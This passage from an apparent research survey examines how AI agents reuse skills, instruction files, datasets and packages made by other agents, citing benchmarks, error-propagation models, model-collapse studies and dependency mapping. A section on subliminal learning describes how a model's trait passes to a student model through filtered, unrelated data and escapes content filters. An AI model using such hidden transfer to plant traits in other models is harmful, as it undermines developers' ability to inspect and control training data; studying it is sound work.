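Merge rates can overstate how far others accept agents' work, because the approval often comes from the person who ran the agent or from an agent working for them. In September, 90% of agent-started pull requests merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. Amplifying examined 268 merged agent pull requests in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, and found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. Help Net Security's *Small teams are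 the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025, which found that 79% were each handled by a single developer.

More direct measures would be agents' visits to documentation, their package downloads and their calls to MCP servers. None of the trackers above counts any of these, and the data they do offer are poor substitutes:

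- **Documentation.** A website can count requests, but it may not be able to distinguish an agent from any other program. Heavy machine traffic doesn't settle the matter either. Each push to GitHub can trigger thousands of reads by automatic testing and scanning systems, as Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, and GitHub has had to add hardware partly for that reason.
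- **Packages.** A download counter goes up whether a person, a test system or an agent ran the installer. Amplifying does report 24.8 million weekly npm downloads of coding agents' command-line programs, but those are downloads *of* agents, not *by* them.
- **MCP servers.** An agent's software calls a server directly, without going through the registry. The records sit with thousands of separate operators, and a public total would require many of them to share their logs.

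Researchers should be able to estimate how much agent-written code relies on other agent-written code by finding packages with commits marked as agent-written, then looking for such commits in the projects that depend on them. The estimate would be crude, because a package with one agent commit among thousands would count.

### The records that would answer the question

A proper measurement needs three facts about each artifact: who made it, who loaded it, and whether the result became a new artifact that others could use. For the river example, the records would look like this:

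| Artifact | Made by | Loaded by | New artifact published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | First agent | Second agent | Guide |
| Parser | First agent | Third agent | Skill |
| Guide | Second agent | Third agent | Skill |
| Skill | Third agent | Fourth agent | Data service |
| Data service | Fourth agent | Nobody yet | None |

Other agents used three of the four artifacts, or 75%. In calculating the reproduction number, the skill appears under both the parser and the guide. If it counts as half a new artifact for each, the parser led to 1.5 new artifacts, the guide to 0.5, the skill to 1 and the service to none. The average is 3/4 = 0.75.

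That figure is below one mostly because the counting stopped before the service, which came last, had time to lead to anything. A fair estimate would require tracking every artifact for the same period, perhaps six months, including the ones that nobody loaded. It should also involve recording whether the same person or company controls both the agent that makes an artifact and the agent that uses it, since a team's agents reading their own notes differs from strangers' agents building on each other's work.

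Different organizations hold different parts of this information. Registries record who published a package, but not whether the publisher was an agent. The companies that run agents can often see which files an agent opened, but may not know what happened to its output. EpochX's design would record these links, but only for work inside its own market. A company that runs coding agents could learn much more from a random sample of sessions whose users agreed to take part. It could log every outside artifact the agents loaded, then check six months later which of their outputs someone had published and another agent had used.

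## Do agents work better with what other agents made?

Agents sometimes work better with what other agents made, but material that people have selected and checked usually helps them more. Researchers have compared agents' results with and without an artifact for skills and repository instruction files.

### SkillsBench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. They estimated that all but six would take a specialist at least an hour without AI. Each task runs in its own container, and a hidden program checks the result. Agents attempted every task three times without skills and three times with *curated* skills, which contributors took from public repositories or wrote from their own expertise. A curated skill could explain how to handle a type of problem but could not contain the answer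 to the task.

Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In one task, which resembles the river example, agents had to use US streamflow records to find the stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard method, fitting a Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the exact function calls. With the skill, they passed 68.5% of the time.

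These gains are probably larger than an ordinary user would see. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the curated skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for the average public skill. *SWE-Skills-Bench*, described in the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), tested 49 public skills for software engineering, which raised the average pass rate by only 1.2%. Thirty-nine of the skills made no improvement, and three made results worse.

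On three of the 18 combinations, Li, Liu and colleagues also tested skills that agents wrote themselves. One agent received the task, its environment and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with instructions to write skills for this type of task but not to solve it. In a separate session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills, without seeing the first agent's reasoning.

Compared with using no skills, curated skills raised the pass rate on these three combinations by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while agent-written skills lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

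To find out why, Li and colleagues read through some of the solver sessions. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the solver never opened the skills. That explains why the skills didn't help, but an unread file shouldn't do much harm either, so it doesn't explain why scores fell. (They also picked runs with unusually large gaps, so 10 in 12 may not be typical.)

They found that the process did harm in two ways. One arose with Claude Code, where the creator and solver shared one trial, so writing the skill could use up the time for the task. In one such trial, the creator made a correct 3D file in a temporary folder as a check, but the trial ended before the solver produced anything.

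The other problem was that some skills presented errors as fact. In a skill for a task about the mass of a scanned object, an agent warned that the coordinates were in millimetres and supplied a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it, and their answers were off by a factor of a thousand. The assumption was defensible, though, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept millimetres too.

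### MUSE-Autoskill

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE-Autoskill*, got a better result on 75 tasks from the same benchmark. Their agent first attempts each task without skills. If the attempt yields something usable, the agent turns the record of that attempt into a skill, and a new run of the same agent retries the task with it. They also tested Codex and Claude Code this way, with GPT-5.5 as the model in every case.

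| Experiment | Agent and model | No skills | Agent-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| SkillsBench | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| SkillsBench | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% |
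| MUSE-Autoskill | MUSE-Autoskill, GPT-5.5 | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

The paper reports that agent-written skills beat the benchmark's curated skills, 85.2% to 81.2%, on the 47 tasks for which MUSE-Autoskill produced a skill. But across all 75 tasks, with tasks that had no skill scored as zero, the agent-written skills closed about half of the gap between using no skills and using the curated ones.

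The averages also imply that MUSE-Autoskill scored almost exactly zero on the other 28 tasks when it had no skills. With the curated skills, it scored about 24%. So its own skills made it more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, while curated skills also got it through some tasks it couldn't do at all. This makes sense, because an agent that never solves a task has no solution to write down as a skill.

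Codex with GPT-5.5 was tested in both experiments and scored similarly in each without skills. Using its own skills lowered its score by 11.3 points in SkillsBench but raised it by 2.7 points here, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Leaving out the 28 tasks can't explain it either, because scores across all tasks also rose.

Attempting a solution first probably matters most. In SkillsBench, the creator had to write instructions for something it was told not to do, while in MUSE-Autoskill it could describe steps it had already tried. MUSE-Autoskill also shows the agent a list of the available skills at the start of each task, which probably helped too.

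Testing before reuse seems to explain less of the improvement. If a MUSE-Autoskill skill comes with tests, it must pass them before other runs can load it, but only 8% of the skill packages had any. The rest went through weaker checks, such as a trial run. None of the packages from Codex and Claude Code contained tests, but those agents still improved.

A serious limitation of the design, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that each skill came from one attempt at a task and they tested it on that same task. Even on the same task, one skill lowered the score for controlling a heating system from 80% to 20% because it prescribed a calibration procedure that had worked once but was unreliable in later runs. On a separate benchmark with 100 task instances, MUSE-Autoskill passed 43% without skills, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones.

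Lin and colleagues also gave the skills to a different agent, Hermes, a setup closer to a real artifact chain. Skills from MUSE-Autoskill raised Hermes's score from 37.2% to 51.9%, above the 48.0% it reached with human-written skills. Skills from Claude Code raised it to 46.0%, but those from Codex made no difference. One agent's skills can therefore help another, at least when both run the same model on tasks the first has already solved.

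### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

*SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and laboratory experiments (ScienceWorld). Language models turned records of expert solutions into skills, which agents then used on tasks that didn't overlap with those records. Agents with skills earned about 40% more reward and took 30% fewer steps than a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average reward on ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks rose from 61.9 to 91.0.

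So models can write skills that work on new tasks if they have good solutions to learn from. But the solutions here came from experts, not the agents' own attempts, and a simulated household is much more uniform than the work people give to agents.

Results are less consistent when agents learn from their own work. In *SkillFlow-Bench*, another benchmark in Li's survey, agents start each family of related tasks with an empty library and add or revise skills as they go. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 71.1%. Kimi K2.5 gained only 0.6 points despite using skills in two-thirds of cases, and GPT-5.3 Codex lost 6 points. These models are older than today's best, which may well write better skills.

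### Instruction files for coding agents

Files such as `AGENTS.md` make a useful test because both people and agents write them. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 tasks from 12 less well-known ones. The agents worked either with no instruction file or with one they had generated using their recommended settings. On the 138 tasks, the researchers also tested the agents with the file that the project's developers had written.

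Agent-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, differences small enough to be chance. They also raised costs by 20% and 23%. Developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Developers' files did better than agent-written ones in a direct comparison (p = 0.038), but this was the only one of four comparisons to reach significance, and each agent tried each task only once.

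The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it wasn't mentioned. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost. Most of the agent-written files included an overview of the repository, but having one didn't help agents reach the files they needed to change any faster. Stronger models didn't consistently write better files.

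By contrast, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with an instruction file finished about 20% faster on average and produced about 20% fewer output tokens. The token savings came mostly from a small number of runs with very high token use, so the effect may depend on whether a file prevents a mistake that would use many tokens.

In a smaller experiment that illustrates this, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested two agents on 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on success, though a trial of that size would often miss even a large one. In one project, however, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. The other agent, Codex, showed no such speedup. Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly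 failed and found mistakes in design or coding rather than missing facts about the project.

An agent can work out a project's layout by looking at it, but it needs 20 minutes to learn that the tests are slow. This difference may also explain why curated skills in SkillsBench added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the usual procedures.

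### Why a larger library can hurt

If a registry contains five river skills with nearly identical descriptions, and only one handles bulletins from the right authority, an agent that sees only names and descriptions could easily load the wrong one. Each new skill may help with some tasks but make the right skill harder to find for others.

Li's survey cites a controlled study, *Single-Agent-Skills*, in which agents got worse at choosing skills from one flat list once it held around 64 to 128 of them. At about 100 tokens per entry, 128 skills take up only 12,800 tokens, so the problem is probably confusion between entries more than a lack of space. The threshold probably depends on the model and on how similar the skills are. Public collections are far larger. Li and colleagues counted about 2 million skills, including some duplicates across sources.

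Giving an agent even a few extra skills may reduce their benefit. In SkillsBench, curated skills raised scores by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause.

Pass rates can hide poor skill selection. In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) mixed the right skills for each task with two unrelated ones and three that looked similar but didn't apply. They point out that an agent can choose a wrong skill, recover through trial and error, and still pass the final check. The same mistake may make it fail the next task.

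Better retrieval usually means searching for a few candidate skills first, reading more than their descriptions, or organising skills by what they require and produce. Li notes that there is no shared benchmark for comparing these designs, so there is no general figure for how much of the decline they reverse.

The available results suggest that cleaning up a skill library helps a little. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) merged duplicate skills, repaired or retired faulty ones, and added missing checks, which raised the success of existing retrieval methods on household tasks by 0.68 to 2.90 points. The full system, which also checks that one skill's output fits the next skill's input, reached 79.5% success with a library of 200 skills, 8.8 points above the best alternative. Libraries of more than 229 skills included artificial faulty ones, so the results at those sizes may not reflect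 how real libraries grow.

### How an admission test works

EpochX's design relies on an admission test to keep bad skills out of the library. A thorough one would work roughly like this:

1. An agent proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one.
2. The system runs any scripts in an isolated environment. If something fails, the agent gets the error message and can try to fix it.
3. Agents attempt a set of test tasks with and without the skill.
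4. The system counts the failures that the skill fixed and the successes that it broke.
5. If the skill does more good than harm, it enters the library. The system tests it again when the model or a tool changes.

If a skill fixes *r* failures and breaks *b* successes across *n* tasks, its net effect is (*r* − *b*)/*n*. For example, a river skill that fixes eight failures and breaks three successes in 50 tasks has a net effect of 5/50, or 10 percentage points. Counting only the fixes would overstate the effect as 16 points.

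Testing can make a large difference. Li's survey reports that removing the component that checks new skills from a system called *CoEvoSkills* lowered its pass rate on SkillsBench from 71.1% to 41.1%. When the practice and checking stages were removed from another system, *SkillWeaver*, its agents did worse on the hardest web tasks than agents with no skill library.

Some admission tests measure quality but not usefulness. SkillNet has a language model grade each skill on safety, completeness, executability, maintainability and cost, and runs any code in an isolated environment. On a sample of 200 skills, the grades agreed almost perfectly with those of human reviewers. But a skill can be safe, complete and easy to run without adding anything to what an agent already knows.

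The main weakness of any such test is that success on known tasks may not carry over to new ones. In SkillsBench, an agent-written skill helped most clearly on a task about fixing a web page whose layout kept shifting. The skill listed the exact faulty components and the labels that the checker would look for, so it would pass an admission test based on that task but be of little use on any other website.

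Tests written by a skill's own author can also repeat the author's mistakes. An agent that wrongly treats river levels as metres will probably write a test that expects metres, so the faulty skill will pass. Tests from someone else, on rivers the author never saw, would be much more informative. They matter even more if other agents will build on the skill, because its errors could spread.

### When reuse pays

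Making a skill costs something up front, so it has to save enough later. If making it costs *m*, testing it costs *t*, and each use reduces the cost of a task from *c₀* to *c₁*, then *n* uses pay for it when

*n*(*c₀* − *c₁*) > *m* + *t*.

On the 47 tasks where MUSE-Autoskill produced a skill, making one took a median of 364,000 tokens. Using it reduced the median for a task from 579,000 tokens to 499,000, so by the fifth use a skill would have saved more tokens than it took to make. This estimate leaves out separate testing and the failed attempts that never led to a skill. Codex's skills raised the median from 325,000 tokens to 922,000, but cut the time per task by more than half. A skill can also be worth making if it raises the chance of success.

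Reuse is therefore most likely to help when a task comes up often and the artifact contains something the agent would struggle to work out alone. The author needs to have solved the task already, and someone else needs to have tested the result on different examples. The agent also has to find the artifact among competing ones. In the river example, a sentence giving the unit of the water levels could help a lot, while a description of the parser's folders would probably just add to the cost.

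## What happens to errors as they pass down a chain?

Errors can add up over a long chain, even if each agent is reliable. In the simplest model, each link is right with probability *r*, independently of the others, and a single wrong link spoils the result. A chain of *n* links is then right with probability *r*ⁿ. If *r* = 0.98, the probability is about 82% for 10 links and 36% for 50.

Now suppose a check catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors at each link. An error gets through with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*), so the whole chain is right with probability

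[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

| Links | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |

In this model, a chain of 50 links with a good check is more reliable than a chain of 10 links with none. Real chains differ from the model in several ways, some of which make them more reliable and others less.

### Some errors matter more than others

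Many errors do no harm. A misspelt word in the guide to the river parser changes nothing for an agent that reads it, but "metres" instead of "centimetres" could ruin every flood alert. Whether an error does harm also depends on how the data is used, since a rounding error too small to see on a chart could push a river level over an alert threshold.

Some tasks have exact tests, whose results don't depend on which model did the work. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the language's rules, and a proof checker rejects a proof with an invalid step. For errors that such a test covers, *c* is close to 1, and a long chain can be almost as reliable as a short one. But a compiler doesn't catch a parser that reads the wrong column. Even with large test suites, Carlini's agents often broke features that had worked.

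Links also differ in reliability. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) examined pipelines that begin with a planning agent and found that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures started with a flawed plan. The planner's error rate ranged from under 1% to about 40%, depending on the model and the test. A check is usually most useful at the least reliable link. For example, if the first of 10 links fails 20% of the time and the others 2%, the whole chain succeeds 67% of the time. Adding a check that catches 90% of errors raises this to 82% if it is placed at the first link, but only to 68% at any other.

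*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that the timing of checks matters a great deal when each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the sources. In the simple model, it makes no difference whether an error is caught immediately or at the end. With no check, 60.7% of false claims survived the pipeline. A check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%, equivalent to catching about 4% of the false claims that reached it. According to the paper, earlier rewriting had destroyed the information the checker needed. An agent can compare "250 centimetres at 09:00" with the river authority's bulletin, but "levels are high" gives it little to compare.

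### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model is a poor checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

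Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes seem harder for another good model to catch. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

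Checking helps a chain less if the maker and checker tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each is right 98% of the time on questions with three wrong options, and that any disagreement leads to a correct repair. If their errors are independent, the checker misses a mistake only if it also errs (a 2% chance) and picks the same wrong option (a one in three chance). A 50-link chain is then right more than 99% of the time. But if the checker errs on half of the questions the maker gets wrong (an assumption), and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases (the figure from Kim and colleagues), it misses 30% of mistakes, and the chain is right only 74% of the time.

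More recent studies also find strong correlations between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Part of the vote's shortfall may come from including weaker models.

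*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Checks that bring in outside evidence, such as running the code or fetching the original bulletin, are likely to be more useful than checks that only ask another model. Even artifacts by very different makers can fail together if they rely on the same package.

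### Text passed from model to model

Errors in the simple model are random, but language models that repeatedly rewrite a text tend to push it in particular directions. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They gave the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five runs for each combination of model, text and instruction.

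Toxicity (rude or disrespectful language) quickly fell to near zero. Positivity changed little when models rephrased the texts, but changed more under the looser instructions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B shortened the texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

Perez and colleagues describe this drift as a pull towards an *attractor*, a value that texts approach from many different starting points. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

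final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, further chains bring the property closer to an attractor, *I*/(1 − *s*). The strength of the pull toward it is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 400 characters and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would be 600 characters after one chain of 50 steps and 520 after a second. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a task that leaves less room for change also limits drift.

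The result of a single step can therefore be a poor guide to the result of a long chain. When the models wrote texts inspired by a given one, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Repeated translation can also distort the facts in a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts, 150 from each of three collections, into another language and back 100 times. Another model judged how many of the original facts survived. The texts lost facts slowly when translated through French, German or Dutch. News articles lost facts roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French.

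One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off the vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After the article had been translated into Thai and back 10 times, it described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. By the 50th round trip, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. By the 100th, the compensation had gone to a small car. The number 50,000 stayed the same throughout while its meaning changed, so a check that only compares figures could miss these errors.

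Using two different models in one chain didn't solve the problem. The pair did worse than either model alone when the chain went through French, and better than one but worse than the other when it went through Thai. Stricter instructions and less randomness in word choice reduced the drift but did not eliminate it.

Both experiments used small or older models, and newer ones would probably preserve facts better. The experiments also made every step rewrite the whole text from the previous version. Agents in an artifact chain can often copy a file unchanged or go back to the original, and neither causes this kind of drift. The results therefore apply mainly to chains of summaries, translations and rewritten documentation.

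### Data as an artifact: model collapse

An agent that reads a faulty guide makes a mistake on one task, but its underlying model stays the same. A faulty dataset is different because the fault can become part of a new model trained on it. The best-known risk with datasets is *model collapse*, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose the rare cases in the original data and may eventually produce little that resembles it.

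Sampling can remove rare cases even when a model is perfect. Suppose one in 1,000 river bulletins has an unusual flood format, and a perfect model of the bulletins generates 1,000 new ones. The chance that none has the flood format is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on the new bulletins can't recover the format. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and their training is imperfect.

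In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real text. They produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some errors it would never have made. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

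In a reply, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that real developers don't throw away old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, errors rose with every generation. When they added the output to everything that came before, errors stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic.)

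They also explain the difference with a simple linear model. If each generation adds an error *e* and its data replace the old, the total after *n* generations is *ne*. If the data accumulate, the contribution of generation *i* shrinks to *e*/*i*², and the total is

*e*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65*e*.

After 10 generations, the total error is therefore 10*e* with replacement and about 1.55*e* with accumulation. Keeping the old data limits the average error but may not preserve every rare case. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on all the accumulated data still seemed to stop generating details such as glasses.

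Other researchers disputed that accumulation is enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some who argue that it only delays collapse and others who found that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Some of this dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in the literature. In one case, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group said it was not because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in models that train on a growing mix of real and synthetic data, but they expect some rare cases to disappear. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 reply, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

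Newer experiments support this concern about rare cases. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), a tiny model learned from 60,000 characters of Darwin's writing. After six generations with only synthetic data, coverage of rare words had fallen to 4% of its starting value. With 30% fresh data in each generation, it settled at 41%. Much of the loss came in the first generation because the model misspelt most rare words. A larger model would probably lose fewer of them.

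The evidence from released models is more mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the variety of answers from 105 language models. One DeepSeek release, v3-0324, had trained on a related model's output, and the paper treats its loss of variety as a real-world glimpse of the loop. But a later release, v3.2, also had synthetic data in its ancestry, and its answers were among the most different from those of other models. The amount of collapse seems to depend on how developers select and use synthetic data, not just on whether they use it.

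With many models, it also matters which ones learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) prove in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* that a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data, such as a fixed collection of human text.

In one example, a model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second model trains on the first model's output and on a stable source, and it also collapses. Good data from one source therefore doesn't make up for continued learning from a source that drifts. The proofs cover linear regression and related statistical methods, and assume that each round's data replace the last round's, so developers who keep old data might get a better result.

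### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a less obvious way for one model's output to affect another, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers the teacher produced, and the student often began to name cats as its favourite animal.

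Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that a filter discards any output containing anything except correctly formatted numbers, and that the student never sees the instruction to love cats. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and for some animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

In Cloud's experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. A proof from the same work helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights (the values that determine what a model does), a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output can't move it further from the teacher overall. The change that gave the teacher its preference for cats presumably also slightly altered the numbers it generated. A student with the same starting weights can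 learn to reproduce those numbers through a similar change, which also gives it the preference for cats.

Filtering for visible content does not remove the trait, because no single item contains it. A filter that deletes every mention of cats leaves the statistical pattern in the numbers intact. To test how simple that pattern can be, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies. These random numbers passed on 40–92% of the preference in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models, so much of the signal in OLMo probably lies in the order of the numbers or how they relate to the prompt.

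Ordinary language can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrased texts faithfully. Student models trained on its paraphrases of unrelated texts chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often. The increase was 18 points when the original texts contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used GPT-4.1 as an additional filter, and some traits still got through. When the training data consisted of summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

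Tang and colleagues found that a teacher can pass a preference to a student with a different base model, but the effect is much weaker. Among Pythia students that showed the preference more strongly than any control model, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when the teacher had the same base model. It was 0.8 points when the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student through numbers.

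Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 such pairs. Developers do use this method, but it requires access to the teacher, so a published dataset of finished text doesn't normally carry the same risk.

Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect weakened or disappeared if the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a model's input) differed between training and testing.

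*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) tracks a preference for owls through 10 generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. If every step had lost the same proportion as the first, less than 0.3% would have remained. But the decline slowed, although two of the three chains used teachers chosen because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter.

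Inspecting the model that made a dataset may be more informative than inspecting the data, but asking the model questions could also miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, yet their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as in the teachers with the owl preference. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt.

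## What happens when artifacts depend on other artifacts?

The data service in the river example has one direct dependency and two transitive ones, few enough for a person to check by hand. Some real skills depend on hundreds of other artifacts, and very few skills list their dependencies. A missing or faulty dependency matters more when users can't easily replace it and when many agents rely on it.

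### Dependencies hidden in prose

Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, mapped the dependencies of 1,434,046 skills. They started from SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files on GitHub, and downloaded about 87% of the skills it listed on 6 June 2026.

The skill format has no standard field for dependencies, so a program called SkillDepAnalyzer looks for them throughout a skill's text. It first separates the header from the body and collects every possible reference to a package, another skill or an outside service. It then decides which of these are real requirements. An installation command counts without further checks. A package name in a sentence counts only if the registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding words suggest that the skill needs it. This excludes packages that appear only in an example or a troubleshooting tip. The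 program repeats the process for each skill it finds and looks up what each package requires, until it finds nothing new. It records services but doesn't trace what they depend on.

To test the program, two researchers separately marked the dependencies in 500 skills and settled their few disagreements. The program found 98% of the dependencies they had marked, and 92% of those it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.95. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model given the same task, scored 0.52. None of the five standard tools for listing software dependencies scored above 0.25, largely because they don't detect skills or services. The program also scored 0.95 on 100 complete dependency graphs, each with three to five levels.

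These scores may slightly overstate the program's accuracy. Jia and colleagues chose the 500 skills to include plenty of dependencies, about three per skill, whereas most skills in the full collection seem to have none. Any dependency the program reports for a skill that has none is wrong, so across the whole collection, fewer than 92% of the dependencies it reports may be right.

| Direct dependency on | Skills | Share of all skills |
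|---|---|---|
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.9% |
| A package | 221,925 | 15.5% |
| An outside service | 319,013 | 22.2% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.6% |

Only 1.4% of skills had a header field that could declare a dependency. Even if all of those fields were accurate, over 96% of the skills with dependencies would declare none of their dependencies.

Names don't identify skills reliably either. About 59% of skills share their name with at least one other, and skills with the same name nearly always have different contents. If the instructions for a flood-alert service include "use the river-levels skill", two agents could follow them correctly and load different skills. Only a fifth of skills have a version number.

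Reuse is more concentrated among skills than on npm. Jia and colleagues measure this with a normalised Gini coefficient, which is 0 if authors reuse every skill equally and 1 if all reuse goes to a single skill. It was 0.925 for links between skills and 0.944 for links from skills to packages, compared with 0.87 for npm. However, the npm figure comes from a 2019 paper, and a young collection in which most skills have few users may naturally score high. The 20 most reused skills receive only 14% of the links between skills, but a fault in any of them could still reach many others.

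### Three skills, 1,938 components

A skill called `windows-95-web-designer` depends directly on three other skills and no packages. Those three depend on further skills with their own dependencies, and the full graph contains 1,938 components, of which 1,754 are packages. Three of the components are direct dependencies and 1,935 are indirect, so the dependency amplification is 1,935/3 = 645, compared with 2 for the river service.

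The median skill has an amplification of 0.5, but amplification reaches 23 at the 90th percentile and 130.5 at the 99th. Jia and colleagues examined the extreme cases by hand and found that they are often coordinators, which name a few other skills to do specific jobs. Each of those skills brings in its own dependencies.

The graph's 1,938 components are best understood as everything a careful reviewer would have to check. An agent wouldn't use them all in a single task, because the count includes optional dependencies and agents usually open a further skill only when they need it.

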